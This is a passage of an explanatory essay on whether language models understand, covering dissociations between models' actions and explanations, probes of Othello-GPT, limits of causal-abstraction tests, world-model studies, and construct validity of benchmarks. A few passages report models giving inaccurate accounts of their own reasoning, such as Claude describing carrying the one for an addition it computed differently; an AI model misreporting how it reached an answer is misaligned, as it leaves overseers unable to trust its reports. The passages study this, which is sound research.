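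For one program, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from outside its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so the speed-up must have had another cause. In the other task, the model recognised that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy didn't work, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

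Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires coherence, grounding and a "basing relation", meaning that the agent acts as it does because of its explanation. On this view, the model lacked understanding in both tasks. It misidentified why it had succeeded with the compiler, and its correct diagnoses of the network didn't lead to effective fixes.

The individual cases support this better than the percentages do. If the two figures for the network cover the same rounds, both the change and the explanation succeeded in at least 50% of them (60 + 90 − 100). For the compiler, the overlap could be anywhere from 13% to 41%. We can't tell from either overlap whether the model acted on its explanation. To find out, a researcher could give the model a different diagnosis and see whether it chooses a different remedy.

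The measurements have weaknesses too. Chacón Sartori assumed that the required answer format guaranteed coherence, and did not measure it. An explanation could count as grounded because a measurement moved in the right direction by chance, and Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points in these scores. The tasks also differ in ways other than how much the model could see. For example, engineers have written about compilers for decades, so the model may have learned reliable rules of thumb from that writing.

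The success rate with the compiler seems to depend heavily on the set-up. When Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, the average share of helpful changes was at best 33%, compared with 72% in the main result. Versions of the models that reasoned for longer showed the mismatch between action and explanation in 20% of cases rather than 50%, but they were worse at making programs faster. The results show that the same model can give a clear explanation and take a successful action without either supporting the other, but they come from two models at the turn of 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

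### When two abilities come apart

Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability fails while a related one stays intact. These experiments support Queloz and Beckmann's warning that it is risky to infer one ability from another in a language model without first checking that the two occur together in that model.

It is harder to decide which of the two abilities, if either, counts as understanding. Dr A, who judges by performance, would say that Claude Opus 4.5 understood compilers fairly well, since most of its changes helped. Chacón Sartori denies this, looking at the same rounds. Dr A and Chacón Sartori disagree about whether understanding a compiler includes knowing why a change works, so more data wouldn't settle the matter, just as it wouldn't for Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode.

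People also show dissociations. Chacón Sartori cites experiments from 1977 in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that healthy people gave plausible but false reasons for their own choices. Many skilled craftsmen can't explain what they do. We don't usually conclude that such people understand nothing, so a dissociation in a model isn't enough to show that the model understands nothing. It would help to compare how often, and in what ways, people and models fail on the same tasks.

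A failure can also have more than one possible cause. GPT-4o defined the rhyme scheme and correctly said that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", but it wrote "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". It may have had no stable concept of rhyme, or it may have had one but chosen the word for its meaning without checking the sound. If the second explanation is right, the model should make this mistake less often when it can draft and check its answer first. If the mistake persists, the first explanation becomes more likely, although the model might also be bad at checking.

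## What can be read from inside a model?

GPT-4o wrote "soft" where its poem needed a rhyme for "out", and the poem alone couldn't show whether the model lacked a concept of rhyme or had one and didn't use it. The computations inside a model as it writes can provide further evidence. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same text again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Finding out what the numbers represent is harder. Most of the detailed work uses small models.

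### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from another model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a text mentions a bridge. She runs the model on thousands of texts, records its activity at one layer (one of its successive stages of processing) and labels each record "bridge" or "no bridge". The simplest probe is linear, which means that it computes a weighted sum:

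score = **w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "bridge". Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the scores match the labels, and the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

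A probe's accuracy, like mutual information, measures what an observer can learn from the model's activity, so high accuracy shows that the information can be recovered. Accuracy also depends on the examples used. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe for "politician" may detect politics, or people in general, if the negative examples don't rule this out.

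A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares it with a floor, the accuracy achievable without the ability being tested, and a ceiling, the best accuracy possible. If the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling is 1, a probe with an accuracy of 0.90 has recovered 0.30 of the 0.40 headroom, or 75%.

### Reading the Othello board

The best-known use of probes involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

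In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves, without telling it anything about the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

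The researchers then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Next, for each test position, they adjusted the model's internal activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then let the model finish its prediction. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

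Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also work if they are trained to classify each Othello disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Their accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with about 75% for black and white. The same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so reading its colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the model's internal representation by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

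Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* compared probes against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so a probe gets credit only for information about flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" had an accuracy of 0.99 and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and compared them without using probes. They lined up one model's internal activity with another's without telling the program which positions corresponded, and report up to 99% accuracy. They consider this stronger evidence that the models learned the board. But models trained on the same games could also be similar because they learned the same habits of play, so the agreement alone doesn't show that they learned the board. When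 the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even with the most training data.

### When the probe does the work

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could itself compute the board from moves it reads in the model's activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises this concern about the original nonlinear probes.

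In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or what the probe has memorised. Suppose a probe can tell nouns from verbs. The researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model doesn't represent the random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If the probes score 97% on the real task and 93% on the random one, the 97% is weak evidence that the model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. Scores of 95% and 70% would be stronger evidence, even though accuracy on the real task is slightly lower.

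The untrained network serves a similar purpose in the Othello study. Its activity preserves a good deal of information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probes were still wrong about a quarter of the time, so they couldn't work out the board from just any record of the moves. Training might still have arranged the moves in a way that made the probe's calculation easier, but the linear result makes this unlikely, because a weighted sum is too simple to play out a game. The model's predicted moves also changed when someone edited the board represented in its activity, and there would be no reason for this if only the probe had computed the board.

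### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model with no variable for jet streams. Someone who knew what to look for could find jet streams in its calculations, but nobody would say the model understands them.

Kenneth Li explained the intervention test by imagining a crow that overhears people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. A grid of seeds by its perch shows the current board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds. Li explicitly declined to conclude from this that the crow, or the model, understands Othello.

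Othello-GPT passes this test, but it doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods.

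Whether unused information counts as a world model depends on the definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. A good probe could show that a representation meets this definition, without any intervention. A stricter definition also requires the representation to affect what the system does, which rules out the jet streams.

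### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Intervention tests, which check whether a network follows a particular algorithm, can also go wrong. Researchers choose a map that links each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activity. They take the activity that supposedly holds one variable during one run, insert it into another run, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

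Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can then be mapped to any algorithm. They also demonstrated the problem on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do this task, but with a sufficiently flexible map they passed 100% of the swapping tests for an algorithm that solves it.

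Philosophers had found a similar problem decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we define A as the rock's first or third state and B as its second or fourth, the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. Putnam used his argument against a view he had once defended, that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. Searle concluded that whether something is computing depends on how an observer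 chooses to describe it.

A common reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that Putnam matched the rock only to what actually happened, whereas a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. The swapping test includes this requirement, since it checks what the network would have done if one variable had been different. The 2025 result shows that the requirement isn't enough by itself, because someone who can choose any map can satisfy it.

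The map's complexity therefore has to be limited, and most researchers allow only linear maps, which are too simple to contain an algorithm of their own. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and linear probes for black and white pieces would have missed the Othello board. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and conclude that the test needs assumptions about how networks encode information.

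Requiring a map to work on new inputs and fail on an untrained network also helps. The Othello probes met both requirements. The map should also be much shorter than what it is supposed to reveal, like the key to Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A.

Beckmann and Queloz also look for matching structure. They plotted the directions the linear probes had found for the 64 squares, and the directions for neighbouring squares lay next to each other, roughly in a grid. They admit that Li and colleagues had seen a weaker, more jumbled grid with an untrained network, so part of the pattern may come from the method. Separate probes can also miss important structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, a distinction that 64 independent probes don't capture.

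### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for a world model from a language model's outputs. They trained a small model on taxi rides through Manhattan, each recorded as a starting point, a destination and the turns in between. According to Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, the model gave accurate directions 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the map that its routes implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park, and streets that supposedly ran northwest but faced east. The model also did much worse when the researchers forced it to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map.

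That conclusion went too far, at least for a version of the model trained on random walks through the city. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside this version and found a highly faithful map. They traced its errors to how the model tracks its position. On detours, or when the destination is twice as far away as in training, the model records its position too weakly. Noise builds up until the representation of the wrong intersection becomes active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. This is better evidence of a map than another successful probe because it explains which routes go wrong, although the model remains unreliable on those routes.

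In the follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, though a model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's laws should have learned this task easily. The formula that best fitted these predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

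The model had not learned Newtonian mechanics in a form it could reuse. It may still have learned something about planets, because predicting a planet's path doesn't require a correct law of force. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately without one.

The same study took models trained on Othello and trained them further to reproduce the board. When a model got the board wrong, its version often allowed the same next moves as the correct one. This suggests that the models preserved the differences between boards that mattered for predicting moves and represented other differences less accurately. The result is compatible with the successful probes, because a probe shows whether information is present, while further training shows which information a model uses most readily when it learns something new.

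### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models. They assume that understanding means grasping connections, so their account is based on internal models.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's activity. This one became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it was strongly active only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but at a level of activity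 that never occurs in normal use. The researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity using a few active features at a time. Specialists still debate whether such features belong to the model or are partly artefacts of the autoencoder.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and, at its best, keeps those facts up to date. The main example is the Othello board. In a version of Othello-GPT trained on random moves, a prediction depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal. In a version trained on championship games, it also depended on squares far away, as a good player's choice would.

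Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one general procedure. An example is modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues trained a small network to add with a limit of 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 counts as 13. The network learned its training examples early but failed on other sums, as LOOK-UP would. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

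The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn. It added two angles α and β with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The total wraps around the circle, so the network never has to subtract 113. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, which is 1 for the right answer. An answer one step away scores almost as high, at 0.998, so the network repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores highly on all five. On a circle that turned 40 times as fast, for example, the same wrong answer would score −0.61.

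This happened only when training included a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions. The network in effect replaced a table with a rule, which is what defining understanding as compression requires. It is harder to say that the network understands numbers, because it can only add modulo 113.

### Many mechanisms at once

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann argue that each output of a large model usually comes from many mechanisms that work in parallel and vary in quality. They compare a language model to a jury that must deliver one verdict with nobody presiding. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jurors change every day and leave notes for their successors.

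When Anthropic's Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, a sound method taught in school but not the one it used.

In other cases the mechanisms interfere with one another. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one procedure) that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations". In a study of balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the model already had the mechanisms it needed to succeed.

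Finding a crude shortcut inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because the shortcut may be part of a good method, as it is in Claude's addition. Finding that a known circuit is inactive doesn't show this either, because another circuit may do the same task. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task, they found several sets with little overlap, each sufficient on its own.

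Queloz and Beckmann therefore replace "Does it understand?" with a narrower question about a task and a range of cases. On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case activates "sound circuitry" in the right way and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound if its mechanisms reflect the relevant structure of the subject. The taxi model had a sound map but failed to locate itself on it. The GPT-4o rhyme could have gone wrong at any of these points, and the poem doesn't show which. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how reliably those mechanisms govern what the model does.

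Researchers at Anthropic described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The researchers traced the model's internal features and found that the symptoms in the prompt had activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which then activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis. A doctor would have good reason to trust an answer reached this way more than one that came straight from associations between words.

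The definition makes it very hard to establish that a model has no understanding of a subject, because neither a failure nor a missing circuit shows that understanding is absent. Somebody also has to judge which mechanisms reflect the subject's structure, and the triviality results show that this judgment depends heavily on how the mechanisms are interpreted. Queloz and Beckmann rightly require an independent reason for the interpretation, but such a reason is hard to find in a model with billions of parameters. They accept that nobody can fully reverse-engineer the largest models, and would settle for evidence about one type of task at a time.

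### Map users and mapmakers

Even if a model has a meaningful representation and uses it well, it may lack other abilities that people associate with understanding. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same program for finding routes. They answer every question about the map identically, including questions about routes nobody has considered before. Both then receive reports covering all 15 possible connections in a different environment, where the same six places are connected differently. One system draws a new map and the other keeps using its old one. No question about the first map could have revealed this difference.

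Wu distinguishes five achievements that the phrase "learned the concept" can refer to. A system may recognise something in different forms, apply a rule or map, acquire a new one from a full description, acquire one from examples, or retain it for later. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence of recognition, and the circuit for modular addition is evidence of application.

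The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. Wu accepts the claim if it means that the model uses a representation of the board to predict moves. The claim would need further evidence if it meant that the trained model could work out the rules of another game, because the training process discovered the board, not the trained model.

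The example of the two map users shows only what is possible. Wu doesn't claim that any real language model resembles the system that can't draw a new map, and many models plainly can take in new rules from a prompt. The distinction between reading maps and drawing them matters because someone who reads maps well can usually sketch one, so when we hear that a person understands a city, we expect them to be able to do both.

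The last difficulty is deciding which system to credit with a success. In some attempts at Chollet's grid puzzles, a language model proposes candidate programs, and other software tests them against the demonstrations and runs the chosen one. Success is then good evidence that the model and software together can find a rule from examples, but it doesn't show that the model could do so alone.

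## How can anyone tell that a test measures understanding?

When a language model and a separate program solve a puzzle together, their success is evidence about the pair. Even when a model takes a test alone, a good score is evidence of understanding only if the test measures understanding. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Since Cronbach and Meehl wrote about construct validity in 1955, psychologists have worked out several kinds of evidence for it, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them.

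### Checking a reading test

Suppose a team builds a benchmark to measure how well language models understand what they read. It has 1,000 newspaper articles, each with a four-option multiple-choice question, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. The best model scores 90%.

Content evidence concerns whether the questions cover the construct. Understanding a text includes finding stated facts, working out what the writer left unsaid, following an argument and noticing irony. If a model can answer nearly every question by finding the sentence that shares the most words with it, the benchmark covers little more than finding stated facts. The choice of texts matters too, because success on newspaper articles may not predict how a model will do with contracts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. Some benchmarks reuse questions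 from an exam that bans calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, and success on those questions doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on the benchmark should also do well at summarising a story in their own words. Discriminant evidence comes from tests of something else, which should correlate less with the benchmark scores. Suppose the team's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with another reading test and 0.78 with a general-knowledge quiz, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two correlations are so close that both reading tests may largely measure how much a model knows. The team can investigate by asking the questions without the articles. If the best model still scores 70%, it didn't need the articles to answer most of the questions, and its 90% is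 weak evidence about reading.

Predictive evidence shows whether scores predict something people care about outside the test. The team could have several models summarise tenancy agreements and ask lawyers to count the mistakes. If models that score high on the benchmark make as many mistakes as those that score low, the benchmark doesn't help a law firm choose a model, though it might still measure understanding of the news.

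### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked at how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each one.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the articles gave a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). A contested definition can still be useful, because readers can check the questions against it. If the reading team says that "comprehension" includes noticing irony, they can see whether the questions test for it.

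About half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, which convergent evidence requires. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The questions came only from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and partly from such data in another 27.0%.

Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 76%. The margin of error on the first score is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so the second model could easily be just as good. Readers need these statistics to judge whether the models differ, but the statistics can't show that a benchmark measures the right thing.

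These percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to use judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same article, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, as an example of how to check a test. Its creators noted that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model might get one wrong because it misread the question. Bean and colleagues would measure the two skills separately. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want a clearer argument before anyone treats a high score as evidence of general logical reasoning.

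### Estimating hidden capabilities

One way to improve on single benchmarks is to look for a few hidden capabilities that explain the scores on many of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a version of factor analysis, the method psychologists use to study human abilities. With two hidden capabilities, it treats each score as

score = (*w*₁ × capability 1) + (*w*₂ × capability 2) + error

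The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ differ from test to test. Nobody observes the capabilities directly, so a computer program searches for the weights and capabilities that best reproduce the correlations among the observed scores. Anything specific to one test is counted as error.

Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64, but it was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list.

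In a standard factor analysis, one dominant capability explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns found that the number of parameters in a model explained about 47% of the variation in this factor, and concluded that the factor was mostly a stand-in for model size.

Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its test scores. The second relationship follows an S-shaped curve because a score can't go above 100% or much below the level of guessing. Kearns found three main capabilities, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Based on the tasks that depended on each, Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to intuitions about meaning, such as recognizing sarcasm, and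 to reasoning over many steps.

However, the S-shaped curve alone, without information about size, gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the curve, not because Kearns accounted for size. A correlation with size also doesn't show that a general ability is an illusion, since we should expect that correlation if larger models are more capable across tasks.

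As a further test, Kearns hid one task at a time and used the capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the best scores on it. The new method beat an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks and had a lower average error (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This approach doesn't require a definition of "understanding" in advance, which is convenient when people disagree about what the word means. The program returns numbered factors, and the researcher names them by looking at which tasks each one groups together, so a name such as "reasoning" is the researcher's interpretation. If none of the 19 tasks requires understanding, none of the factors will measure it.

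### When tests agree for the wrong reason

Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability without measuring it, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, scores on different tests of language models can correlate because larger or more recent models tend to do better on almost everything.

Tests can also share a flaw. All 19 of Kearns's tasks used multiple-choice questions, so a model that is good at picking plausible options would do well on all of them. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The reading team could test reading and arithmetic, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers. If multiple-choice reading scores have a correlation of 0.70 with multiple-choice arithmetic scores but only 0.45 with written reading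 scores, the format affects the scores more than the subject does.

Kearns suggests that even if individual benchmarks are flawed, many of them together should give a better estimate by the law of large numbers. This works if their errors are independent. If 100 tests each have an independent error of about 10 points, the error in their average is about 1 point (10/√100). But if the same 10-point error affects all 100 tests, the average is still wrong by 10 points, and the close agreement among the tests makes it look more trustworthy. Regnault could have been misled in this way if his air thermometers agreed with one another but shared an error.

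Researchers need a theory to predict, before they see the scores, which tests should agree and which shouldn't. Otherwise, they can't tell whether tests agree because they measure the same construct or because they share the same error.

### Building a nomological network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down such a theory before they build a test. For "reasoning", Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. The procedure has four steps.

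1. **Draw the network.** List the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or judging a logical argument, and say how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In this example, it should go together with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. **Build a benchmark for each task.** Check its content, whether it agrees with an independent benchmark for the same task, and whether it predicts what people want to use it for.
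3. **Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning.** Across many models, check whether the average correlates with the other capabilities as the network predicts.
4. **Resolve any conflicts.** Repair the benchmarks or revise the network.

As in Cronbach and Meehl's account, the network supplies the definition, so two researchers with different networks mean different things by "reasoning".

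The approach does not assume that anything inside the model corresponds to reasoning. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues are stricter, holding that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers studying their internal mechanisms have mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model does addition or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Borsboom and colleagues object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if the attribute did exist, it would produce the predicted correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary step.

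The fourth step is the hardest, because when a prediction fails, either the test or the theory could be at fault. Kearns describes a 2024 example in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them carefully. Kearns thinks researchers can't expect to apply a whole theory of human abilities to language models without distorting it.

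The scores don't show whether the benchmarks or the human theory is at fault. A researcher who always blames the benchmarks will never find evidence against the theory. Revising the network after every failure will eventually produce one that fits, but "reasoning" may by then mean something nobody set out to measure. A sensible compromise is to revise the network on one set of models and tasks, then test its predictions on another.

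### Mapping what a model would do

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, think that most benchmark scores aren't measurements. They imagine people who have no theory of heat trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. These people dip eight things into it, including glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their hands, and note whether each one reacts. Five of the eight do, so they announce that the tea's temperature is 62.5%. The number tends to go up with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which things they happened to have. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a set of maths problems has the same weakness.

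They propose treating a capability as a disposition, a property that concerns what would happen in certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one finds out how the chance of breaking depends on the force. To measure a capability, one finds out how the chance of success depends on the demands of the task, which they write as

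*p*(*v* | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, π is the set of features of the task or situation that affect *v*, and θ is the set of properties of the system. The researcher holds θ fixed, varies π and records how often *v* occurs.

The reading team would first specify what they are testing, because a model with a search engine is a different system from the same model alone. They would then propose features that make a text hard to understand, such as how many separate sentences a reader has to combine to answer the question. They would have to measure these features without looking at how models perform, because otherwise "hard" would just mean "what models get wrong". Finally, they would test the model many times at each level of difficulty.

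Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly when the answer is in one sentence, 84% when it has to combine two sentences, 60% for four and 30% for eight. An ordinary benchmark would report only an average, which depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions need one sentence and the rest need eight, the model scores 83%, but if the proportions are reversed, it scores 43%. The four figures don't depend on the mix, and they show how accuracy falls as the model has to combine more sentences.

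Voudouris and colleagues make a related criticism of fitting models like Rasch's to AI scores without a theory of the task. Researchers using this method infer a question's difficulty from which systems fail it, so adding one system to the comparison can change the estimates for another. Two questions can also come out as equally difficult for completely different reasons. Voudouris and colleagues accept the method where a theory predicts the difficulty, as in some research on human memory.

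The dispositional approach requires a definition of the behaviour and a theory of what makes that behaviour harder, but it doesn't require a complete definition of understanding. Nobody yet has a well-tested theory of what makes a text or a maths problem hard for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues expect the first theories to be wrong and to improve with testing, as happened in early thermometry. Their examples, including one about arithmetic, are illustrations rather than experiments.

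They also hope to predict behaviour in conditions that nobody can test, such as dangerous tasks, by studying safer tasks with the same features. Engineers estimate the strength of materials in a similar way. But this assumes that the pattern continues outside the tested range, and Wedgwood's clay scale shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

This kind of map describes what a system would do without specifying how, so it would satisfy Dr Benchmark but not Dr Decode.

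### Leaked questions and changed wording

A test can stop being valid after it is published. One cause is contamination, where a model's training text includes the test questions or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a benchmark without help from memory, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It gets those right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). A weaker model that has seen more of the questions could outscore a stronger one.

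Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string", an unusual sequence of characters that makes copies of the test easier to find in training data. Researchers can also check for contamination by testing models on new questions of the same kind. When they did this for GSM8K, models did significantly worse on the new questions, probably because of contamination. A drop could also mean that the new questions were harder, so it helps to give both sets to people too.

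Scores can also depend on wording. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically altered how well models did. How much this matters for validity depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the reading team rewords a question and the model's answer changes, that is direct evidence against understanding, because recognising that two sentences mean the same thing is part of reading. If a chemistry benchmark shows the same effect, the model may know the chemistry but have trouble with the phrasing. In both cases, a score based on one wording can be misleadingly precise. Testing five wordings and reporting the range of scores, say 65% to 80%, is more informative than reporting only the 80%.

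### Goodhart's law

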